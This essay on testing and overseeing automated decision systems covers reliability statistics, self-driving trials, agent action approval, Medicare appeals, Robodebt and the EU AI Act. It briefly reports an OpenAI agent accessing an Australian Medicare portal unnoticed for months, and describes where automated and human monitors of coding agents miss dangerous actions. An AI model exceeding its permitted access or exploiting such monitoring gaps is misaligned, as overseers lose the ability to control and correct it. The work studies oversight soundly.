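Bayesian inference lets an assessor take into account the good reasons she already has to trust a system, so she needs less testing to become confident in it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much difference this makes for self-driving vehicles. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A developer that relies on test driving alone needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its vehicle's fatality rate is no higher.

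Suppose that, before any road testing, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the vehicle is 100 times as safe as human drivers, perhaps because it has a simple backup system that engineers have verified thoroughly. She uses conservative Bayesian inference, so she assigns the other 10 per cent to whichever possibility would most weaken her conclusion. In this case, that is a vehicle only slightly less safe than a human driver, because of all the vehicles less safe than a human driver, it is the hardest to detect through road testing.

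Her odds that the vehicle is good enough therefore start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply her odds by about 2.1. A clean record of 69 million miles is 2.1 times as likely from the safer vehicle as from the worse one, so 69 million miles are enough. If she had started with only 10 per cent confidence, the test would have to multiply her odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. A sceptic who starts with so little confidence needs more driving than someone who ignores prior beliefs.

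A short test can help a lot if prior confidence is strong. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on fewer than one case in 2,000, and who can say nothing about the remaining 1 per cent. Within that 1 per cent, the system might fail every time, so a cautious estimate of the chance of failure on the next case is just over one in 100. After only 50 cases without a failure, the estimate drops to about one in 1,750, because those cases have made high failure rates very unlikely. Further successes can't take it below one in 2,000, because the expert gave no reason to believe the failure rate is lower than that.

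### Why a fix restarts the count

Suppose the checker finds a wrongful refusal at the 1,000th claim, and a developer patches the rule that caused it. The agency can't safely count the 999 successes and disregard the failure on the grounds that the fault has been fixed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. The agency can't even assume that the patched software is as reliable as the old version was just before the failure. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain that confidence is to run the new version for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

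The patched software is therefore a new system, and its count starts at zero. Yin and colleagues found that faulty fixes are not rare in operating systems.

Restarting the count after each failure discards the evidence from earlier failures. A system that fails on one claim in 1,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of passing the 4,600-claim test at least once in ten attempts, even if the fixes between attempts did nothing.

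*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997. It is more cautious than restarting the count after a fix, because it keeps both the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing. In the paper's example, the assessor wants a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 cases will all succeed, and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start. She needs 4,602 cases if none fails and 9,229 in total if one does. If the failure came at case 1,000, restarting would require 4,602 more cases and the cautious rule 8,229. Even if the failure came at case 4,602, the cautious rule would still require 25 cases more than restarting would.

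Those figures depend on the assessor's starting beliefs. When Salako and Muhammad specified the same beliefs only in part and took the worst case, the totals rose to 46,861 cases without a failure and 52,320 with one. Other ways of dividing up the beliefs gave different figures, all several times larger than the originals. The rule also assumes that the fix did no harm, so an agency that doubts this has to allow for its doubts too.

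An agency can carry over some of its evidence about the old version if it has a good argument that the change did no harm. But *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that an assessor who starts from her beliefs about the old version will make predictions that are too optimistic once she has seen the new version in operation, even if she is certain that the new version is better.

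Improving a system can make its remaining faults harder to detect, so an assessor who relies on her beliefs about the old version may underestimate how often the new one fails. Suppose the old software failed on either one claim in 1,000 or half of all claims, and the assessor thought the two equally likely. The update left the first rate unchanged but would have reduced the second to one in 100. After 50 claims without a failure, an assessor who used her beliefs about the old version would rule out a failure rate of one half and settle on one in 1,000. But a system that fails on one claim in 100 has about a 60 per cent chance of processing 50 claims without a failure, so the right estimate, allowing for both possibilities, is about one in 220.

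Zhao and colleagues calculate how much extra testing a vehicle needs when the assessor is unsure whether a change has made it worse. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is just enough for the assessor with strong prior confidence. The developer then replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If she is 99 per cent sure, B has to drive about 19 million miles without a fatality, and if she is 80 per cent sure, about 170 million.

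The last figure is more than twice what version A needed from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong direct grounds for trusting A, but her only grounds for trusting B are a fairly weak comparison with A. Beyond a certain point, a longer record for A increases the mileage B needs, because the best explanation for that record is that A was exceptionally safe, and B could still be worse. Salako and Zhao mention a 2021 study that extends these arguments about improvement to a wider range of situations.

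It is hard to become 99 per cent sure that an update does no harm. If all we know about a process is that it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). They were writing about methods of developing software, but the formula also fits a series of updates. After 20 harmless updates, the chance that the next is harmless is 21 in 22, or about 95 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent takes 98 harmless updates in a row, and someone has to establish that each one was harmless, which a log entry reading "fault corrected" doesn't do.

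### Why reliability growth slows down

An analyst can look at the trend across versions instead of treating each one separately. Reliability-growth models estimate a program's current and future reliability from the times between successive failures, as developers try to fix each fault that appears. Littlewood and Strigini say that these models often predict well when the reliability goal is modest, provided that the test cases resemble real use. Analysts can learn which predictions to trust by comparing several models on the same program's failures.

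This approach comes closest to treating a record of corrected errors as evidence of reliability. It works best early on, as Littlewood and Strigini show with data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure | Running time divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

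Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost 12-fold, but the program's reliability rose less than fourfold. This happened because faults differ in how often they cause trouble. A fault that affects one claim in 50 shows up within days and a developer removes it, but one that affects a claim in 50,000 takes months to appear, and removing it barely changes the failure rate.

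Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1984 study by Adams of large software systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A program with 300 such faults would fail because of one of them about once in 17 years. A developer could fix and log all 300 without users noticing any improvement. If the program ran on thousands of machines, however, the same faults could together cause failures every week.

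Adams's evidence also suggests that the reliability of some large systems levels off after a long history of fixes. At that point, another fix has no expected benefit because it is as likely to make the program worse as better. Most growth models don't capture this because they either assume that every fix works or average out the setbacks.

Averages are a particular problem for an agency deciding whether to trust the version it is about to use. Zhao and colleagues point out that an improving trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement. If the latest update makes things much worse, the model will keep predicting a low failure rate until the failures begin. They consider such predictions useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough.

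### Staged deployment

Since large claims need so much evidence, an organisation may do better to make a small claim and extend it as the evidence comes in. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give this common practice a mathematical form. They ask how much longer a vehicle can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds a limit set in advance, rather than whether it will be safe for its whole life.

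Their answer is

*T*(future) = *k* × *T*(past),

where *T* is an amount of operation, such as vehicle-months, and the past operation has been free of mishaps. The multiplier *k* depends on the limit and on how confident the assessor was at the start that the system had no dangerous fault at all. For a 95 per cent chance of no mishap, the requirements include:

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (*k*) | Prior confidence needed that there is no dangerous fault |
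|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Suppose the assessor is 92 per cent confident at the start, and a fixed number of vehicles then run for two months without a mishap. With *k* = 5, she can be 95 per cent confident about the next ten months.

The calculation uses the fault that would most weaken this claim. A fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes them very rarely probably won't cause one in the next ten months. The worst fault lies between these, with about a 31 per cent chance of causing a mishap in the first two months. Because it didn't cause one, the probability that the vehicles have this fault falls from 8 per cent to 5.7 per cent. If they do have it, the chance of a mishap in the next ten months is 84 per cent. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 4.8 per cent chance of a mishap from this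 fault, just within the limit.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted operation sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation rises with the square of time, and the permitted calendar time becomes (√(*k* + 1) − 1) × the time so far. With *k* = 5, a year without a mishap supports about another year and five months, rather than five years. A decision-maker who finds this too short can slow production.

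Bishop and colleagues also show how a trial can expand. An assessor who starts with 80 per cent confidence and will accept a 10 per cent chance of a mishap has a *k* of 3. One month with one vehicle therefore supports a month with three, and the resulting total of four vehicle-months is enough to support a month with nine. If all goes well, the total is then 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or a little over four months for the nine vehicles.

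The method suits simple systems in controlled settings, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. A complex system that relies on machine learning is unlikely to be free of dangerous faults, so Bishop and colleagues use the method for such systems only in early trials, when a very low failure rate is almost as good as zero. A single mishap ends the confidence. The vehicles and the way people use them must also stay the same, unless someone can show that a change did no harm. Bishop and colleagues warn that with machine learning, repairs might only make the failure rate fluctuate, with no lasting improvement.

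The starting confidence has to be justified too, and experts have been badly wrong about it. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, rejects this way of justifying tests on public roads. In his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argues that it exposes road users to undue risk, whether the justification rests on test mileage alone or on the system being "probably perfect". He says releasing updates in phases has the same problem.

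The arithmetic supports part of his objection. The formula covers every stage except the first, which has no record behind it. An assessor who is 80 per cent confident that there is no dangerous fault must accept up to a 20 per cent chance of one, and people near the first vehicle may be the first exposed to it. The chance of a mishap over the whole trial can reach 20 per cent even if each later stage stays within the 10 per cent limit. The people who bear these risks are mostly not the ones who benefit from the later, safer service.

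Bishop and colleagues can reply that someone has to use a new system first, and that their method at least requires the risk to be stated and kept to a level accepted in advance. An organisation that expands a system's use on intuition takes a similar gamble without knowing its size. This is a good answer to the charge of recklessness, but it doesn't address who gets to accept the risk, since a regulator or manufacturer sets the limit and pedestrians have no say in it.

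Koopman proposes building up the safety case in stages rather than building up the mileage. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In related work that Bishop and colleagues cite, he and others recommend updating the case with early signs of trouble, such as near misses, rather than waiting for accidents. Bishop and colleagues also need this kind of evidence to justify their starting confidence, so the two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests. Koopman and Bishop's group disagree about how far a clean record justifies expanding the system's use.

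The benefits agency can avoid much of the problem by having caseworkers decide every claim as before while the software decides the same claims in the background. The agency then checks a sample of the software's decisions. This puts no claimant at risk, because nobody acts on those decisions. Developers can't test a self-driving vehicle entirely this way, because other road users react to what the vehicle does.

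### Trials with human overriders

Many trials have a person ready to step in. This protects the people affected, but it means the results measure the system and the person together.

Suppose a vehicle makes a potentially fatal mistake every 100,000 miles, and its safety driver prevents 999 out of 1,000 of the resulting crashes. Together they have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, slightly better than the American average. If the developer removed the driver because of that record, the vehicle would have a fatal crash every 100,000 miles.

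The benefits agency could make the same mistake. When caseworkers reviewed 10,000 decisions by a system that had made 1,000 errors, 850 errors remained. There would also be 850 errors if the system had made 2,000 and caseworkers had overridden 60 per cent of them while wrongly overriding only 50 correct decisions. Someone who saw only the final results couldn't tell which system the agency had.

Developers often cite the number of human interventions as evidence of safety. California, for example, has required companies testing self-driving vehicles to report "disengagements", when control passes from the software to the driver. Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate doesn't measure safety. A nervous driver may take over when there is no danger, and an inattentive one may miss a danger that, by luck, doesn't cause a crash. As the software improves, the driver may also trust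 it more and pay less attention, so interventions can fall faster than the need for them. A company that wants a better figure can also try to reduce interventions instead of risk.

Evidence about how the software and its human reviewers perform together is good evidence if the organisation intends to use them together. It stops applying if the reviewers, their workload or their information changes much. An agency that tested the software with experienced caseworkers who had ten minutes per claim has learned little about how it will perform with new recruits who have two. Removing the reviewers also changes the system, so the count of failure-free cases starts again.

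To learn about the software alone, the agency should record each decision before a caseworker sees it and independently check a random sample, including decisions that caseworkers accepted. With vehicles, the assessor has to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

### How far self-correction can support trust

Self-correction within a decision can support trust by making the final decisions better. If the correction step stays the same, it is part of the system under test, and testing does not have to start again when the step changes a refusal to an approval. Before correction, 200 checked decisions from the agency's system would contain about 20 errors, and the agency could claim with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was below about 14 per cent. After correction, it would expect to find about nine errors and could claim a rate below about 8 per cent.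 The evidence for this stronger claim comes entirely from the 200 checked decisions. Deleting the log of corrections would not weaken it, although faults would then be harder to diagnose.

A simple checker that never changes may also justify some confidence in advance, because engineers can sometimes verify it thoroughly, as they might verify the rule that holds any payment of £50,000. But Bishop and colleagues caution that nobody can work out how effective a safety monitor is without considering the system it monitors. If the main software learns and starts making different mistakes, an unchanged checker may miss more of them.

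Self-correction that changes the software for later decisions makes evidence harder to accumulate. A designer could argue that a learning system remains the same system as it learns. The calculations don't allow this, because they assume that the probability of failure stays constant. Suppose the agency checks 200 decisions a month and never finds an error. This is the strongest claim it could make about the current version, at 95 per cent confidence, just before each change:

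| Time between changes | Decisions checked per version | Error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 46 | 6.3% |
| One month | 200 | 1.5% |
| Six months | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| Fifteen months | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Software that corrects itself every week may well be getting better, but the agency would be using a new version before it had enough evidence about the old one. It could never show that the error rate was below 6 per cent without checking more decisions or arguing convincingly that the changes were harmless. A caseworker's growing trust in the software can't replace that evidence, because trust can grow even when the error rate doesn't fall.

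The agency could avoid some of this by letting the software look for errors and propose repairs continually, but installing the repairs together only twice a year. It would test each new version on claims with independently established answers. For faults too harmful to leave for six months, the agency could send the affected claims to caseworkers until the next version was ready, or install the repair at once and withdraw its earlier statement about reliability until it had checked enough new decisions.

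## Limits of time, volume and reversibility in deployment

An override prevents harm only if a person can notice the problem, decide what to do and act in time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm.

Suppose the benefits agency holds each refusal letter for an hour. A caseworker who opens the claim after 40 minutes and needs six minutes to read it can still stop the letter. If she opens it after 58 minutes, the letter goes out while she is reading. After that, only a reversal can help the claimant, who may miss a rent payment while waiting.

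Noticing a problem can take far longer than deciding what to do about it or acting. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified in September. Even a perfect off switch would not have helped against this access before August, because people can't respond to a problem they don't know about.

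Reversing a decision doesn't always undo its effects. An agency can pay a claimant the money it wrongly withheld, but it can't give her back a flat she has lost. An engineer can restore deleted files from a backup but can't recall an email that a customer has already read.

An organisation can give its staff more time by delaying the effects of a decision, as the agency does with its letters. This helps only if someone checks the decision before the delay ends, so the agency needs enough staff to keep up.

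### Reviewer workload

If caseworkers spend six minutes on each of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims, they need 1,000 hours a month. A caseworker who does nothing else for 160 hours a month can read 1,600 claims, so the agency needs six or seven caseworkers. If it has only two, they can either spend less than two minutes on each claim or keep to six minutes and leave 6,800 unread.

Reviewing only some claims may be better than reviewing them all, if the agency picks the right ones. The imperfect checker in an earlier example referred 737 of the 1,000 wrong decisions and 2,286 of the right ones to caseworkers. Reading those 3,023 claims takes about 302 hours. At the override rates assumed earlier (60 per cent of wrong decisions and 5 per cent of right ones), the caseworkers fix 442 errors and create 114, leaving 672 errors in total. Reviewing all 10,000 claims left 850 errors and took more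 than three times as long. This comparison assumes that caseworkers judge referred claims as well as any others. Selective review also leaves 263 wrong decisions that no caseworker sees.

American health insurers work at a much larger scale. Under prior authorisation, an insurer must approve a treatment before covering it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that the private plans providing Medicare benefits to 33 million people, most of them older, made 52.8 million of these decisions in 2024 and approved more than 90 per cent of the requests in full. At six minutes each, the decisions would take about 5.3 million hours, or a year's work for some 2,750 people. Medical cases may need longer, but an industry of that size could presumably employ that many reviewers. The limit on review therefore depends partly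 on what an organisation is willing to pay.

Insurers now have to publish how quickly they respond to prior authorization requests. In 2025, large Medicare Advantage insurers took a median of about one day to answer standard requests, for which the rules allowed 14 days, and about half a day to answer urgent ones, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). KFF thinks artificial intelligence and electronic systems probably explain part of this speed.

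These figures measure the time from request to decision, including time in a queue. The median could be one day whether doctors spend 20 minutes on a case or no time at all. The federal rules don't require insurers to report how long a person spent on each request, which anyone judging the quality of human review would want to know.

Software can also stop cases from reaching the people who are supposed to review them. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes an insurer whose staff were supposed to check payment requests from providers with more than one taxpayer number. Because of a programming error, the system didn't send them those requests. In one case, it selected the wrong number and denied payment for a patient's physiotherapy. The insurer found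 the error only after the auditors asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other requests.

### Approval of software agents' actions

A software agent may need a decision from its user every few minutes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do. For the other 720, it would normally have stopped and waited for the user's approval. At 30 seconds each, those approvals would take six hours.

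OpenAI instead had a second agent review the 720 actions, and it approved 713 and refused seven. After a refusal, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three. A user can consider three questions much more carefully than 720, but no person checks the 713 approved actions before they happen. If the second agent wrongly approves one, the user may only be able to repair the damage afterwards.

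Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to act. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay attention when they have something substantial to judge.

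An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence that asking for more approvals can make each one less useful. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

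The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it gives no comparable figure for how often the check blocked harmless commands. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval but notes that it still misses 11 per cent. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

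In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off. Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

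Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. This is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or a correction, and the next was that the agent was slow or doing too much, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean that users prevented more harm.

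For watching to prevent harm, the user must also be able to intervene in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a harmful command partway through may finish before the user has read it. The longest turns last more than 45 minutes, and the user may well be doing something else by then.

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones. If an organisation could identify those 80 in advance, one person could review them all in a working day, at six minutes each, and backups could protect against mistakes in the rest. However, Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions, and Claude often couldn't see the wider system in which an agent was working. If an agent wrongly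 labelled an irreversible action as reversible, the action would go ahead without review.

### What appeals put right

Suppose the benefits agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10 per cent appeal and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects 80 refusals and leaves 920 in place. Better appeal judges would make little difference, because even if every appeal succeeded, 900 people would still go without their money.

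The assumed rates are close to those in Medicare Advantage. KFF reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* gives separate figures for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which look after people recovering from illness or surgery.

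| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeed | Overturned per 1,000 refusals | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 10% | 80% | 80 | 920 |
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 93 | 907 |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 171 | 829 |

Figures for 2025 cover only the largest insurers, which refused 12 per cent of standard requests and overturned 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. The insurers didn't have to report how many people appealed. If people still appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals, the insurers overturned about 77 of every 1,000 refusals.

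In the real data, the 1,000 refusals include correct ones, and the overturn rate is not a reliable estimate of how many were wrong. Insurers overturn 81 per cent of the refusals that people appeal, but people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the appealed refusals are not a random sample. A doctor may also send a document that was missing from the original request, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

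Of 1,000 refusals in 2024, insurers overturned 93 on appeal and upheld 22. Nobody appealed the other 885, so even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, anywhere from 93 to 978 of the refusals could have been wrong.

Narrowing that range requires examining a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. The Inspector General's 2022 audit did this with 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, after discarding ineligible cases. Its reviewers estimated that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. Insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of appealed refusals that year, so treating the overturn rate as the error rate would have overestimated errors about sixfold.

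Appeals corrected few of the mistakes in the same sample. For every 1,000 refusals, about 130 were wrong, and insurers reversed only 30 of those within three months. Insurers reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone appealed. The sample is small and seven years old, and reviewers can disagree about medical need, but it includes wrong refusals that nobody appealed, which appeal statistics leave out.

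The overturn rate also depends on how the appeal works. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF notes that the Inspector General has suggested this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal carefully. Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplace have no automatic medical review of this kind, and they overturned only 47 and 43 per cent of appealed refusals respectively in 2025. A low rate may therefore reflect a weak appeals process rather than good initial decisions.

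Comparing services by overturn rate can also be misleading, because a service with a lower rate can have more reversals per request. Insurers overturned 95 per cent of appealed refusals for skilled nursing but only 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. But they refused 12 per cent of skilled nursing requests and 54 per cent of rehabilitation requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. If about a third of the rehabilitation refusals were appealed, insurers reversed roughly 77 refusals per 1,000 rehabilitation requests, nearly four times the figure of about 21 per 1,000 for skilled nursing.

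A successful appeal may still come too late to prevent harm. The 2022 audit describes a woman with cancer of the womb whose insurer refused a scan needed to decide her treatment. Her provider appealed with more information and got the refusal reversed five weeks after the original request, although the auditors' physicians thought the first request had contained enough. Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, quotes the Inspector General's warning that people who wait longer for rehabilitation after a brain injury tend to recover less function and need more care later.

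### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, shows the risk of removing human checks to handle more cases and then relying on the people affected to complain. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations.

The Department of Human Services compared the income people reported while on benefits with tax office figures. According to Services Australia, which now runs the payments, the department sometimes calculated the debt by averaging when it couldn't explain a difference. Averaging treats income as if the person had earned it evenly over the whole period.

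Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stopped working and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. If the tax data don't show when she stopped, averaging counts the A$13,000 as A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that students were especially exposed to this mistake because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

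Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records only gave staff a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment, according to the commission's report as reproduced by barnoldlaw (2023). A compliance officer examined the file, talked to the recipient and could require information from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department acted on the tax data without confirming them. According to extracts that Self-Employed Australia published from the report, recipients had to provide details that contradicted the department's figure. If they didn't, the system automatically raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

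The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), so someone who received a letter in 2016 might need payslips more than five years old. One person told a Senate inquiry that handing over payslips made no difference (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2022).

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is about 90,000 people a year, more than four times the number of files staff used to review. The department handled the extra volume partly by shifting work to recipients, who had less access to employers' records than its officers did and might not have realised that the calculation was wrong.

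Officials knew of a serious legal problem before the scheme began. In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services warned the Department of Human Services that the law would need to change, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The proposal to Cabinet didn't disclose the plan to use averaging, and the commission found the proposal misleading. By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The government didn't announce until November 2019, nearly five years after the first warnings, that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

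Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals rejected averaging in many cases while it continued. A tribunal could set aside one person's debt, but the department kept using the same method for everyone else. Self-correction would have had trouble detecting the fault because the rule itself was wrong and the software was calculating averages as its designers intended. The people with the authority to change the rule had been told it was wrong.

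In late 2019, the Federal Court ordered, with the government's consent, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The A$1.73 billion is the amount the government had claimed, which differs from the cost of repayment because it could refund only what people had paid. The Royal Commission had a separate budget of about A$30 million. In March 2026, more than 11 years after the first warnings, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its investigation of six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

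Cancelling the debts could restore people's money, but some losses were permanent. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

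## What the law requires of override, logging and correction

The European Union's AI Act makes both safeguards legal duties. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses eligibility for public benefits or scores people's creditworthiness. The Act divides these requirements between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the benefits agency were in the EU and bought its software, the seller would be the provider and the agency would be the deployer.

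The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
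|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as benefits or credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system used by a public authority | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Any other older system | Once its design changes significantly |

A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can avoid the rules as long as it does not change the system's design. It is unclear whether the design counts as changed when a system retrains itself every week.

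The Act also covers only software that "infers" how to produce its output. An introductory note excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, so the Act would probably not cover Robodebt's averaging or Horizon's accounts.

### Logs, overrides and learning under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The purposes of these logs include identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the logs must record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input behind each match and the people who checked the result.

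Article 12 doesn't list what a log must contain for benefits or credit decisions. An agency might therefore comply even if its log leaves out what the caseworker saw, why she overrode a decision and whether an appeal succeeded. Article 12 also doesn't require anyone to establish the right answer in a sample of cases.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Unless another law requires logs to be kept longer, an agency could have deleted the record of a claim by the time the claimant appeals after nine months, even though it can still get the software's specification.

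The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it "in a safe state". Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

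These articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They set no minimum time for reviewing a case and no share of errors that an overseer should catch, and they don't define "effectively". The meaning of a "safe state" is also unclear outside machinery. If stopping the benefits agency's software also stopped all payments, claimants could miss their rent. The agency would therefore have to plan how to continue existing payments and have caseworkers decide new claims.

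Article 14 also does not state how long an override must last. The Boeing pilots could reverse MCAS at any time, but it acted again five seconds later. A benefits system that restored a refusal overnight after a person had overridden it might comply with the article's wording, but it would be hard to call that effective oversight.

Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule, under which two people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. If each catches 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16 per cent. The pair will also reject nearly 10 per cent of true matches if each wrongly rejects 5 per cent. In practice the gain will probably be smaller, because a blurred photograph is hard for both people. EU or national law can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false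 match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but it sets no minimum. Its fourth paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. This rule covers software that refuses people with irregular incomes and then learns from those refusals. Read literally, it doesn't cover mistakes that caseworkers introduce through their overrides.

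Deployers have to monitor the system too. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use. This duty would have mattered in a case like Robodebt, where officials were warned about the method but kept using it.

### Unfinished technical standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act which that standard covers.

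CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, went out for national comment in May 2026. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that an international standard on logging had reached its final draft, but that neither standard was finished. A separate draft covers human oversight and transparency. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), approved a project in March to adopt that draft.

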